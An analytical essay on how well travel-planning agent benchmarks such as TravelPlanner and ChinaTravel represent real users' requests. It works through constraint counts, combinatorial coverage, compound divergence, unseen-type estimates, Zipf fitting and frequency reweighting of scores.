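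The language models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so their success rates are out of date. Newer models may handle more constraints before their performance declines. Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to include between 10 and 500 keywords in a text. According to the summary in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models performed steadily up to a certain number of keywords and then declined more sharply. If the same pattern applies to an agent's constraints, the difference between three and nine constraints might hardly matter for the best agents. But including a word is much simpler than fitting a hotel into a budget, so this needs testing on real planning tasks.

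*Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes a different pattern, in which each doubling of the number of rules lowers performance by about the same amount. Going from one rule to two would then lower it as much as going from eight to sixteen. Suppose an agent meets a single constraint 95% of the time and loses two percentage points with each doubling. It would meet each of four constraints 91% of the time and each of eight 89% of the time. Its chance of meeting all eight would be $0.89^8$, or 39%, compared with 66% if $p$ had stayed at 95%.

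The same paper also separates the length of the rule list from the number of rules checked, which earlier studies usually increased together. This distinction matters for agent benchmarks too. If a user mentions ten things and the marking script checks only four, the other six can still distract the agent, so both numbers are worth recording.

The grading method can hide part of the drop in scores as instructions are added. When Harada and colleagues tested prompts with five instructions, 57% of responses followed all of them according to programmatic checks, but GPT-4o, acting as a judge, accepted 82%. With more instructions, the gap widened to 21% against 66%. The judge was an older model given no worked examples, so a current one may well do better. Still, if one benchmark grades with code and another with a model, differences in how quickly their scores fall may partly reflect the graders.

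### What the travel benchmarks add

Travel constraints can interact in ways that the instructions in these writing tests do not. They often draw on the same budget, so a group that needs an entire room has less left for meals. Sometimes one constraint makes another easier to meet. When GPT-4-Turbo was given all the information, it avoided conflicting means of transport in 56.5% of TravelPlanner's medium requests but 87.5% of hard ones. Hard requests can forbid flying or driving, which probably stops the agent from mixing the two.

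TravelPlanner's scores by difficulty level don't establish how much the number of constraints matters. GPT-4-Turbo's pass rates on easy, medium and hard requests (8.0%, 2.7% and 2.2%) represent only 28, 9 and 7 successful plans, so the difference between medium and hard could easily be chance. The drop from easy to medium is larger, but medium requests add a second constraint and also involve more than one traveler, so either change could explain it.

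Bui and colleagues present a test that seems better, with 60 validation requests in each of three difficulty tiers. Their agent, HiMAP-Travel, passed 78.3% of the easy tier, 65.0% of the medium tier and 36.8% of the hard tier. They also report pass rates for six kinds of constraint in each tier. Multiplying each tier's six rates gives predicted pass rates of 82%, 65% and 35%, close to the observed results.

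But the tiers probably don't differ in constraint count at all. Bui and colleagues assign requests to tiers using this score:

$$\text{days} \times \text{cities} \times (1 + 0.5 \times \text{number of local constraints})$$

If every request has four local constraints, the score is 9 for a three-day trip to one city, 30 for a five-day trip to two cities and 63 for a seven-day trip to three. With equal numbers of each trip type, the mean is 34.0 and the standard deviation is 22.2, matching the figures Bui and colleagues report. The hard tier therefore seems to be just the seven-day trips.

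The average pass rate per constraint fell from about 97% in the easy tier to 84% in the hard tier, apparently without any increase in the number of constraints. The rule against repeating a restaurant shows why. It counts as one constraint on any trip, but a seven-day plan can require up to 21 different restaurants, while a three-day plan requires at most nine. The agent followed this rule in 97.1% of the easy tier and 78.3% of the hard tier. A comparison of constraint counts should therefore use trips of the same length. Otherwise, the effect of length may be mistaken for an effect of the count.

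The figures also call for caution. The passes in the three tiers add up to 60% of the validation requests, but the reported overall rate is 52.78%. Bui and colleagues also give the 36.8% pass rate for a different group, the 40 requests with five or more constraints. The close match between predicted and observed rates therefore only weakly supports independence.

ChinaTravel's synthetic requests allow a cleaner comparison because they share a database and a method of generation. Easy requests have one constraint besides the basic trip details. Medium ones have three to five, or two to five, since Shao and colleagues give both ranges. Their agent passed 52.6% of easy requests and 46.7% of medium ones with DeepSeek-V3, and 60.6% and 46.7% with GPT-4o. If we take four as the typical medium count and assume that the delivery rate stays the same, $p$ is about 0.96 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.92 with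 GPT-4o.

If the human-written requests have about six constraints on average, we would expect the DeepSeek agent to pass roughly 43% of them, using the first of these values. It passed 23.3% of the human-written test set. On these assumptions, the higher constraint count explains about a third of the drop from the easy set. The estimate could easily be wrong by several points, but $p$ would have to be much lower for the count to explain the whole drop.

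### Several concepts in one constraint

Part of the remaining difference may come from more complicated individual constraints. The 1,500-yuan limit on meals and activities in the Nanjing request counts as one constraint, just as a limit on the total budget would, but its code has to use each activity's type as well as its cost.

Shao and colleagues tested models on the human-written test set, counting the basic concepts in each constraint, from one to five. They checked whether each model's code had the same structure as the correct code, ignoring place names. DeepSeek-V3 matched the structure in 63.9% of cases with one concept, none with two and 2.2% with three. GPT-4o matched it in 46.5% of cases with one concept, none with two and 9.1% with three. Neither model matched any cases with four or five.

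In a separate test, the models had to work out which places or types of place the user meant. DeepSeek-V3 was right every time when the request contained one or two concepts, and half the time when it contained five. It therefore had much more trouble arranging the concepts into code than identifying them.

A score of zero at two concepts is probably less alarming than it looks, because the test requires a matching pattern and may reject code that expresses the same condition in another way. GPT-4o did better with three concepts than with two, which suggests that the number of concepts matters less than whether a model has seen a particular structure before. Even so, these results show why a request with one constraint can be harder than one with five. An annotator who only counts constraints would score "at most 1,500 yuan in total" and "at most 1,500 yuan on meals and activities" the same,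 although many agents that handle the first correctly would get the second wrong.

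## Measuring which combinations of constraints are covered

Two requests with the same number of constraints can be very different tests. A benchmark could exactly match the number of constraints in users' requests yet never combine a limit on meal costs with a deadline for getting home. Software testers have a measure for finding such gaps.

### Pairs of settings in software testing

A booking form might accept a discount code or a foreign card alone but crash when a customer uses both. Testers can't try every combination of settings, since 20 yes-or-no settings have over a million combinations. They can instead include every small group of settings in at least one test. According to *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), most software failures come from one setting or two together, and progressively fewer need three or more. Tests that include every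 pair should therefore catch most faults.

The measure is called t-way coverage, where $t$ is the size of the group. A worked example comes from Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, another paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A program has four on-off settings, and the tester runs it four times:

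| Test | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Four settings form six pairs, and each pair can take four values (00, 01, 10 and 11), which makes 24 cases. These tests include 19 of them, so total 2-way coverage is 79%. One of the five missing cases is a and b both switched on. A stricter measure, simple 2-way coverage, counts only the pairs for which all four values appear. Here it is two out of six, or 33%.

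### Full coverage of a short menu

The five kinds of constraint that a TravelPlanner request can include form ten pairs. Each hard request includes the budget and three of the other four kinds, which allows four combinations. Every pair appears in at least two of them, so the sampling rule covers all ten pairs. It also covers all ten groups of three. Three well-chosen hard requests would be enough to cover the pairs, and the test set has 319 hard requests.

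If we also count the absence of a constraint as a value, as in the on-off example, the ten pairs have 40 cases and the rule can produce 32 of them. The eight missing cases are all requests without a budget. This gap matters because some users don't mention money, as in the ChinaTravel request for historic areas and local food in Wuhan. TravelPlanner can't detect an agent that invents a spending limit when the user hasn't set one.

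A larger problem is that these percentages depend on which combinations are counted as possible. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker write that testers can either assume their existing data contain every combination that matters or allow for others that may turn up in use. If a small driving simulation includes snow under cloud and dry roads in sunshine, but never snow in sunshine, only the second approach can count the missing combination as a gap.

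For TravelPlanner, the choice makes a big difference. Shao and colleagues list four kinds of constraint that ChinaTravel has and TravelPlanner lacks: required attractions, excluded or alternative places, time limits on particular activities, and cost limits on them. Adding these to the list gives:

| List of kinds | Kinds covered | Pairs covered | Groups of three covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner's own five | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
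| The same five plus four from ChinaTravel | 5 of 9 (56%) | 10 of 36 (28%) | 10 of 84 (12%) |

The requests are the same in both rows. Measuring coverage against a generator's own list of combinations mostly confirms that the generator works as designed. It provides little information about users, so a developer who wants that information has to take the list from users' requests.

Coverage also means less for a language-model agent than for ordinary software. A deterministic program that passes a test once will pass it every time, so one success per combination is enough, but an agent may fail a request it completed earlier. One request can show that the benchmark includes a combination, but estimating the agent's success rate on that combination takes many more.

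### The same parts in new combinations

When an agent does worse on users' requests than on a benchmark, the cause may be an unfamiliar kind of constraint or an unfamiliar combination of familiar kinds. Coverage alone can't distinguish the two. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli et al., 2019) developed a way to distinguish them for models that translate questions into database queries.

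Keysers and colleagues call the parts of a question atoms and the ways of putting them together compounds. A model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Who produced Inception?", which combines familiar parts in a new way. They kept each atom about as frequent in the test as in training, while making the compounds differ as much as they could.

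To measure the difference, let $p_k$ be the frequency of compound $k$ in training and $q_k$ its frequency in the test. Compound divergence is:

$$D_C = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{0.1}\, q_k^{0.9}$$

Compound divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no compound in common. The small exponent on $p_k$ means that whether a compound occurs in training matters much more than exactly how often. Atom divergence uses the same formula on the atoms, with both exponents set to 0.5.

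The same calculation can compare a benchmark with its users. In this invented example, every request has two constraints:

| Combination | Benchmark | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Budget and cuisine | 50% | 25% |
| Room type and transport | 50% | 25% |
| Budget and transport | 0% | 25% |
| Room type and cuisine | 0% | 25% |

Each kind of constraint appears in half of the benchmark's requests and half of users' requests, so atom divergence is zero. Compound divergence is 0.46, close to the 50% of user requests whose combination the benchmark lacks. If the two missing combinations each made up only 1% of user requests, and the other two 49% each, the benchmark would still cover two of the four combinations, but compound divergence would fall to 0.02. This is because compound divergence takes account of how often users request each combination, while coverage counts them all equally.

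In the original experiments, Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network on about 96,000 questions. The networks answered 97% to 99% of test questions correctly when the training and test sets were split at random, but only 15% to 19% when the split had a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom divergence of at most 0.02. Differences in length explained little of the variation in accuracy between splits. The most common error was to leave out part of the question, such as the word "female" in a query about a female film producer.

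These were small networks from 2019, trained from scratch, so the percentages don't show how current models would perform. Later work also casts doubt on the general rule. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reports that accuracy rose with compound divergence (an average correlation of 0.94 over one group of 24 datasets). Accuracy also rose with atom divergence (0.84), so the parts were varying along with the combinations, which Keysers and colleagues had taken care to prevent. Still, a high divergence is best treated as a description of how two sets differ, and finding out whether the difference affects an agent's performance requires running it on both.

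Applying the method to requests that people wrote takes an extra step, because no generator has recorded which parts went into each one. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) therefore looks for compounds in the formal translation of each request. It also relaxes the condition on atoms, requiring only that each one appear at least once in training. ChinaTravel's requests come with code, so a researcher could treat the functions and operators as atoms and the ways of nesting them as compounds.

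### Ten, fifteen and a hundred types

Shao and colleagues report counts instead of divergences. They count 10 combinations of constraints in TravelPlanner, 15 in ChinaTravel's synthetic requests, and 100 in its 1,000 human-written test requests. Of those 100, 85 are new, and the other 15 are presumably the ones found in the synthetic requests. If so, the synthetic requests cover 15% of the combinations in the human-written set, even though the same team designed both with the same database.

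It isn't entirely clear what the paper counts, since it calls the items combinations, types and constraints within a few lines. A type could be the set of constraint kinds in a whole request, such as budget plus cuisine plus train travel, or the structure of a single condition in the code, such as "the cost of meals is at most some amount". The second reading seems more likely, because the paper describes the 85 as new constraints written in its constraint language. If so, the figure shows that people set conditions the generator could not express. On the first reading, people might simply be mixing ordinary conditions in new ways, which should be easier for an agent to handle.

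The figure of 10 for TravelPlanner is also puzzling, because the rules that Xie and colleagues give allow only eight sets of constraint kinds, four of them for hard requests. The total would be ten if hard requests carried the budget plus two of the four other kinds, since there are six ways to choose those two. But the hard requests that Xie and colleagues print carry the budget plus three. Shao and colleagues may instead have counted the pairs of kinds in the menu, of which there are also ten. Eight and ten are both far below 100, but the mismatch suggests that the counts for the two benchmarks may not measure the same thing.

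Real users probably make more than these 100 types of request. A larger sample would contain more types, and the developers had already dropped requests that their sandbox could not check.

### Accuracy on seen and unseen structures

To test whether new types cause trouble, Shao and colleagues compared the structure of each model's code with the correct code, as in their test of constraints with several concepts. The match rate was 93% for structures the models had seen, presumably those in the data used to develop the agent, and 12% for unseen structures. The pattern was similar for all three language models.

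The 12% may understate the models' ability, because this kind of matching can reject valid code. The models are also much worse at writing code than those of late 2026. Some of the drop may come from new parts rather than new combinations. A time limit needs functions that return an activity's start and end times, and none of the synthetic constraints that Shao and colleagues list is about time. Attributing the drop to the combinations would require holding the parts constant, as Keysers and colleagues do.

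The agent's procedure for fixing syntax errors can make the problem worse. A checker looks for these errors in the code, and the model gets several chances to fix them. Shao and colleagues found that models sometimes fixed an error by dropping the constraint. The code then ran, but the search no longer included that condition.

The figure most likely to mislead is that unseen structures make up 84% of "cases", because readers may take it as how often users ask for something new. It is close to the share of types that are new (85 out of 100), so a "case" may be a type rather than a request. If so, a structure that one person used counts as much as one that 200 people used.

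Shao and colleagues also report that accuracy is "9% overall when weighted by frequency". An average over both seen and unseen structures would fall between 12% and 93%, so the 9% probably refers to unseen structures alone. In that case, the 12% was an unweighted average across types, and the 84% probably was too.

The published counts leave the share of requests wide open. Suppose that each request has exactly one type. The 85 new types then account for at least 85 of the 1,000 requests, and the 15 familiar ones for at least 15. The share of requests with a new type could be anywhere from 8.5% to 98.5%. If the match rates stay at 93% and 12%, overall accuracy depends almost entirely on that share:

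| Share of requests with an unseen structure | Overall match rate |
|---|---|
| 8.5% | 86% |
| 40% | 61% |
| 84% | 25% |
| 98.5% | 13% |

The agent's results suggest that 25% is too low, since about 52% of the plans it delivered for these requests with DeepSeek-V3 passed. If only a quarter of the translations were right, either many plans met conditions that were missing from the search, or the matching rejected a lot of good code. Both are possible, but a smaller share of unseen structures would be a simpler explanation.

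If types are structures of single constraints, the share of requests with an unseen type can be much larger than the share of constraints, because a request usually has several constraints. For example, if 20% of all constraints have an unseen structure and each request has five constraints, drawn independently, 67% of requests contain at least one unseen structure. A benchmark report should therefore give the share of types that are unseen, the share of constraints with an unseen type, and the share of requests that contain at least one such constraint. The share of requests matters most to users, since one mistranslated condition can spoil a whole plan.

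### Estimating what a test set misses

A test set can be useful without covering everything people might ask, if we know roughly how often users will ask for something outside it. Developers are right that no test set will ever cover everything. Shao and colleagues also say this, because users keep inventing new conditions and nobody can list them all in advance.

The simplest way to estimate how much a benchmark misses is to set aside user requests that weren't used to build it and count how many contain a type of constraint it lacks. If 300 out of 1,000 do, the estimate is 30%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. ChinaTravel would suit this well because its human-written validation requests came in before its test requests. A researcher could list the types of constraint in the 154 validation requests and count how many of the 1,000 test requests contain a type that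 isn't on the list.

It's also possible to estimate the unseen share from a single collection, using the types that occur only once. Take one request out of a collection of $n$ and ask whether its type appears among the rest. The answer is no only if that type occurred once. Repeating this for every request gives the share that would have been new, given all the others:

$$\text{unseen share} \approx \frac{\text{number of types seen exactly once}}{n}$$

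The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next request will be of a new type is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of requests. Suppose that 40 types occur exactly once in 1,000 logged requests. The chance that the next request is of a new type is then about 40 in 1,000, or 4%. If those 40 types had come from only 200 requests, the estimate would be 20%, and it would be worth collecting more requests.

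Shao and colleagues do not report how many of their types occur once, but the number can't be more than 100. So at most about 10% of further requests from the same source should contain a type that is missing from the 1,000 requests. This holds even if each type is the structure of a single constraint, because 100 structures that occur once can appear in at most 100 requests. The 1,000 requests therefore seem to cover most of what the next person filling in that questionnaire would write, even though the space of possible requests may be endless.

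The estimate applies only to requests from "the same source", meaning people who saw the same instructions and whose requests passed the same checks. Someone estimating the unseen share for a product should count every request, even those that nobody can yet turn into code, and label these as a type the benchmark lacks.

The result also depends on how finely requests are divided into types. Nearly every request is new if budgets of 3,000 and 3,100 yuan count as different types, but almost none are if the only distinction is whether a request has a budget. A sensible test is whether an agent that handles one request of a type usually handles the others. Requests with a total budget and requests with a meal budget fail this test when grouped together, so they belong in separate types.

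A developer can use an estimate of the unseen share to bound an agent's pass rate with users. Suppose the agent passes 80% of requests of familiar types, weighted by how often users make them, and 4% of user requests are of unfamiliar types. Its pass rate with users is then between 77%, if it fails all the unfamiliar requests, and 81%, if it passes them all. If the unseen share is 40%, the range is 48% to 88%, and the developer would need to test some of the unfamiliar requests before quoting the 80%.

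## Measuring how often constraints occur together and reweighting the score

A list of the combinations a benchmark covers doesn't show how often users ask for each one. Failing a combination matters far more if one user in five wants it than if one in a thousand does. To predict how often an agent will succeed for users, a developer needs these frequencies as well as the pass rate on each combination.

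### Counting pairs

The raw material is a set of requests whose constraints annotators have already identified. For each request, note which kinds of constraint it contains, then count how many requests contain each pair of kinds. Shao and colleagues print enough ChinaTravel requests to try this by hand. Here are six of them, of which people wrote the first two and the generator produced the rest:

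- Wuhan, with historic areas and local food (sights, food)
- Hangzhou, to see West Lake on 2,000 yuan (sights, budget)
- Suzhou by train, with Japanese food, 7,300 yuan and two twin rooms (transport, food, budget, lodging)
- Beijing by air, with three double rooms (transport, lodging)
- Nanjing, in a twin room at a hotel with a place to play cards (lodging)
- Chongqing by train, with hotpot, Hongya Cave and 3,000 yuan (transport, food, sights, budget)

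This gives the following co-occurrence table. The diagonal shows how many requests contain each kind at all.

| | Budget | Transport | Lodging | Food | Sights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Transport | | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Lodging | | | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Food | | | | 3 | 2 |
| Sights | | | | | 3 |

The Suzhou and Chongqing requests produce 12 of the 15 pairs, because a request with $k$ kinds of constraint contributes $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. A ranking of pairs therefore mostly reflects the requests with the most kinds of constraint. It's worth making a separate table for each number of kinds, or at least checking whether the ranking changes without those requests.

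Raw counts also favour kinds that are common by themselves. To correct for this, divide each count by the number we would expect if the two kinds were unrelated. With $n$ requests, of which $n_a$ contain kind $a$, $n_b$ contain kind $b$ and $n_{ab}$ contain both, the ratio is:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{n\, n_{ab}}{n_a\, n_b}$$

Budget and transport each appear in three of the six requests, so if they were independent we would expect 1.5 requests to have both. Two do, so the lift is 2 / 1.5, or about 1.33. Six requests are far too few to draw a conclusion from, but the calculation is the same for a thousand.

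We can estimate how often each pair of constraints occurs together in TravelPlanner from the rules that Xie and colleagues give, assuming that the generator picks each allowed kind of constraint equally often. In the 1,000 test requests, the budget would appear about 350 times with each of room rule, room type and cuisine, and about 240 times with transport. Each of the other six pairs would appear about 160 times, so the most common pairs would be about 2.2 times as frequent as the least common. Wu and colleagues describe medium requests as sometimes adding a transport constraint, which would lower the ratio to about 2.0.

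### Uniform, Zipf or something else

The next step is to rank the pairs from most to least frequent and compare the result with simple patterns. Under a uniform distribution, all pairs are equally common. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the pair at rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\lambda}$. When $\lambda = 1$, the second pair is half as common as the first, and the third is a third as common. Word frequencies in a book roughly follow this pattern.

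Shao and colleagues sort the basic concepts in ChinaTravel's constraint language into seven clusters and count how often these occur together in the human-written test requests. They report that the frequencies follow Zipf's law, with a long tail of rare pairs, whereas those in TravelPlanner are relatively uniform. They also find a strong correlation between cost constraints and requirements for transport and lodging, which they attribute to transport and lodging making up most of a trip's cost.

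The contrast with TravelPlanner is believable, since its near-uniform frequencies follow from the way its generator works. Zipf's law is a much more specific claim, and Shao and colleagues report no exponent, fit or test for it. Seven clusters form only 21 pairs, not counting a cluster with itself. This table shows what share of all co-occurrences each pair would have under three patterns:

| Rank of the pair | Uniform | Zipf, exponent 1 | Each pair 17.4% rarer than the last |
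|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 27.4% | 17.7% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| 21 | 4.8% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Top five together | 24% | 63% | 63% |

Only one of the last two columns follows Zipf's law, but they would be easy to confuse on a chart because both would show a few common pairs followed by a long tail.

### Testing for a power law

Zipf's law is a kind of power law, and the standard way to test for one comes from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. Their procedure treats each item's count as a measurement $x$ and asks whether the probability of a count is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$ once the count is large enough. It has three steps:

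1. Fit the law. For each possible lower cut-off $x_{\min}$, find the exponent that makes the observed counts most likely. For whole-number counts, a good approximation when the cut-off is about six or more is $\hat\alpha \approx 1 + n \big/ \sum_i \ln \frac{x_i}{x_{\min} - 1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of counts at or above the cut-off. Then choose the cut-off that gives the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions.
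2. Simulate a few thousand data sets from the fitted law, fit each one afresh, and measure its distance in the same way. The p-value is the share of simulated sets that fit worse than the real one. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if this is 0.1 or less.
3. Compare the power law with rivals such as the log-normal and exponential distributions, by calculating which makes the data more likely and whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

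Fitting a straight line to data on logarithmic axes can give the wrong exponent for a power law. When Clauset and colleagues tried this on a histogram of 10,000 simulated values with a true exponent of 2.5, they got 1.5, while their own method gave 2.49. A plot that looks straight is also weak evidence of a power law. They drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight. At that sample size, their test could not reject the power law for any of them.

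ChinaTravel's table has only 21 counts, and the cut-off removes some of them. Clauset and colleagues recommend at least about 50 to estimate the exponent, and far more to distinguish the law from other distributions. Collecting more requests would make the 21 frequencies more precise but would not add new ones. *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* has the same problem with prepositions. Their frequencies are clearly skewed, but there are too few prepositions to estimate the law's parameters reliably.

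An alternative is to fit the ranks directly. *Bias in Zipf's law estimators* (Pilgrim and Hills, 2021) shows that the method of Clauset and colleagues then overestimates exponents below about 1.5. The method assumes that items have the same order by frequency in the sample as by true probability, but much of the order among rare items is due to chance. One remedy is to rank the items on one half of the data and measure their frequencies on the other half, although items too rare to appear in the data will still be missing.

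The original method also assumes an endless list of possible items. *Fitting Power-laws in empirical data with estimators that work for all exponents* (Hanel, Corominas-Murtra and colleagues, 2016) provides a version for finite lists, which suits a table of 21 pairs. This version can give a reasonable exponent, but it does not test whether a power law fits the data.

A rejection can also be wrong. Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012) point out in *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions* that the Clauset procedure can reject data simulated from a true power law. In co-occurrence tables, the counts are also not independent, because one long request adds many pairs at once, so simulations should resample whole requests rather than single pairs.

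Shao and colleagues also describe the spread of requests across cities as long-tailed, and here the data are clear enough without these refinements. From the most to the least popular city, the 1,000 test requests divide into 178, 152, 152, 139, 118, 75, 52, 48, 47 and 39. Zipf's law with exponent 1 predicts 341 for the first city. Even the best-fitting exponent, about 0.58, predicts 220 for the first city and 98 for the fourth, against actual counts of 178 and 139. Differences this large would almost never arise by chance. Five cities are popular and five are less so, which is a reason to be careful when Shao and colleagues call something else long-tailed.

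### Is cost really tied to transport and lodging?

The link between cost and transport makes sense, but part of it may come from how the researchers counted. They clustered the concepts in the constraint language, so they probably counted functions in the code. Their code for a total budget calls a transport function to add up fares within the city. The Hangzhou request above mentions a budget and West Lake but no transport, yet its code would link cost with transport. If they did count functions, every total budget adds to the correlation, whether or not the user mentioned transport.

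This can't explain the link with lodging, since the code for a total budget has no lodging function. The questionnaire may have contributed to that link, because its examples of budgets for specific activities were lodging and travel between cities. If annotators built the table from users' wording, they would avoid the problem with the code but not any influence from the questionnaire.

The correlation also distinguishes the two benchmarks less well than it seems to, because every TravelPlanner request with a transport or room constraint includes a budget.

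### What an unequal distribution does to a score

If the frequencies are merely skewed, most of the practical argument still holds. An average that counts every combination equally will still misstate how well an agent serves users if the agent's pass rates also differ between combinations. But we lose the ability to extrapolate. Clauset and colleagues warn that distributions that fit the observed data equally well can give enormously different predictions about rare events, so a fitted curve is a poor basis for guessing how many users want something that nobody in the sample asked for.

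Suppose users make requests of 100 combination types, the number that Shao and colleagues counted in the human-written test set, and that the frequencies follow Zipf's law with exponent 1. The share of the type at rank $r$ is then:

$$u_r = \frac{1/r}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{100}} = \frac{1}{5.19\, r}$$

The commonest type makes up 19% of requests and the rarest 0.2%. The 15 commonest together make up 64%. Now take an agent that passes 90% of requests of these 15 types and 20% of all others:

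| Requests | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with only the 15 commonest types | 0.90 | 90% |
| Benchmark with equal numbers of all 100 types | 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.20 | 30.5% |
| Users | 0.64 × 0.90 + 0.36 × 0.20 | 65% |

The first benchmark overstates the agent's success with users by 25 points, and the second understates it by 34. The direction of the error therefore depends on which requests a benchmark covers. A benchmark limited to a few popular requests tends to give scores that are too high, while one whose developers chose requests for variety, as Cheng and colleagues did with the map-service logs for TravelBench, can give scores that are too low.

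Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes a case where a benchmark that weights every region of tasks equally overstates capability. He compares an AI system's knowledge to a bridge with equal numbers of two-metre and eight-metre spans, where the long spans are the dangerous ones. The average span is five metres, but long spans make up 80% of the distance, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Because the model assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the bridge, users meet the system's weaknesses more often than a count of spans suggests. In the Zipf example, users' tasks instead happen to be concentrated on the safe spans.

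With two groups of types, the error is the difference in one group's share between the benchmark and real requests, multiplied by the difference in pass rates between the groups, here $(0.64 - 0.15) \times (0.90 - 0.20) = 0.34$. If either difference is zero, the error is zero.

Agents do not necessarily do better on common types. ChinaTravel's match rate for unseen code structures was apparently a little lower when the researchers weighted it by frequency, which would mean the models did slightly worse on the more common structures.

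The exponent makes a large difference to the forecast:

| Exponent | Share of the 15 commonest types | Pass rate with users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 15% | 30.5% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 44% |
| 1 | 64% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 87% | 81% |

But a developer with a sample of users' requests doesn't need an exponent, because the pass rate depends only on the share of requests in each group, which the developer can count directly. With 1,000 requests, the 64% would have a margin of error of about three points, which would shift the forecast by about two points.

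### Reweighting the score

Reweighting means recalculating the average so that each type counts as often as it occurs among users. If $u_t$ is the share of users' requests that are of type $t$, and $s_t$ is the agent's pass rate on the benchmark's tasks of that type, the reweighted score is:

$$S_{\text{users}} = \sum_t u_t\, s_t$$

Equivalently, each task gets the weight $u_t / b_t$, where $b_t$ is the type's share of the benchmark. In the uniform benchmark above, a task of the most common type would count 19 times as much as it does in the plain average, and a task of the rarest type about a fifth as much. This raises the score from 30.5% to 65%, the correct figure for users.

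Pollsters do the same when too few young people answer a survey, which they call post-stratification. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking (2025)* applies it to language models. The paper used a model to rewrite test questions in different writing styles, but the rewriting failed more often on hard questions, which left too many easy ones. To correct this, the paper grouped the questions by how well models did on them and restored each group to its original share.

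*Importance Sampling is All You Need (2025)* uses a related method that doesn't need types. It trains neural networks to estimate how probable each coding prompt is under the old and new benchmarks, then uses the ratio of the two probabilities to predict a model's score on the new benchmark without running any code. For travel requests, types that a person can inspect seem safer, because a network could easily mistake a difference in wording for a difference in what users want.

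Reweighting can also change which agent scores higher. Suppose a second agent passes 60% of requests of the common types and 50% of all others. It scores 51.5% on the uniform benchmark, compared with 30.5% for the first agent, but with users it scores 56%, compared with the first agent's 65%.

Reweighting doesn't always change a score this much. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference (2026)* recalculated the scores of 15 language models on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. The leading model scored 79.7% with every subject weighted equally, 79.6% with every question weighted equally, and 77.6% with extra weight on science and mathematics. The ranking didn't change. Reweighting also can't move a score outside the range of the pass rates it averages. For example, no mix of TravelPlanner's difficulty levels could have lifted GPT-4-Turbo above the 8.0% it scored on easy requests.

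The price is a noisier score. If the benchmark has $n_t$ independent tasks of type $t$, the variance is:

$$\operatorname{Var}(S_{\text{users}}) = \sum_t \frac{u_t^2\, s_t (1 - s_t)}{n_t}$$

With ten tasks for each of the 100 types, the standard error is 1.2 points for the plain average and 2.4 for the reweighted score. To reduce the latter to 1.2, the developer would need about four times as many tasks of every type. Most of the extra noise comes from the most common type, which makes up 19% of the score but has only ten tasks, so a single failure lowers the score by 1.9 points. Adding tasks of that type would help much more than adding them evenly across all types.

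Running the same tasks again gives a better estimate of the agent's success rate on each one, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability (2026)* points out that it cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Reweighting corrects the mix of task types but not differences within a type. If the benchmark's budget-and-train requests have looser budgets or plainer wording than users' requests, their pass rate will be too high whatever weight they get.

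### Types that have no tasks

No weight can help with a type that the benchmark lacks, because there is no pass rate to multiply. For the benchmark with only the 15 commonest types, reweighting leaves the score at 90%, since the agent passes 90% of each. The other 36% of users' requests remain unknown, so the only safe forecast is a range, like the one for unseen types in the previous section. With $U$ as the share of requests whose types have no task, the general form is:

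$$\sum_{t\ \text{covered}} u_t\, s_t \;\le\; S_{\text{users}} \;\le\; \sum_{t\ \text{covered}} u_t\, s_t + U$$

Here the range is 57.6% to 93.6%. The benchmark score of 90% is close to the upper limit. Using it as a forecast assumes that the agent does as well on requests the benchmark leaves out as on those it includes, which is optimistic for an agent whose developers tuned it on the benchmark.

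A small additional test narrows this range a lot. Suppose the developer draws 50 requests at random from those of the missing types, so that more common types appear more often, and the agent passes ten. Its pass rate on such requests is then probably between 10% and 34%. That puts its pass rate with users between 61% and 70%, a range of about nine points instead of 36. Testing 50 tasks of missing types is usually a better use of annotators' time than adding another 50 of familiar types.

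### Rare requests that are costly to get wrong

Even a correctly reweighted score counts every failure equally. In the example, the rarest type makes up 0.2% of requests, so an agent that failed all of them instead of 80% would lose only 0.04 points. A loss that small is reasonable if the type is an unusual mix of museum and hotel, but far too small if the requests come from travellers with a severe food allergy.

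Suppose an ordinary failure costs the user 100 yuan in wasted time, and a failure on an allergy request costs 50,000 yuan in medical bills. An agent that fails 35% of ordinary requests costs users an average of 35 yuan per request. If 0.2% of requests involve an allergy and the agent fails 80% of them, those failures add another 80 yuan to the average. Allergy requests then account for about 70% of the harm, even though they barely affect the score.

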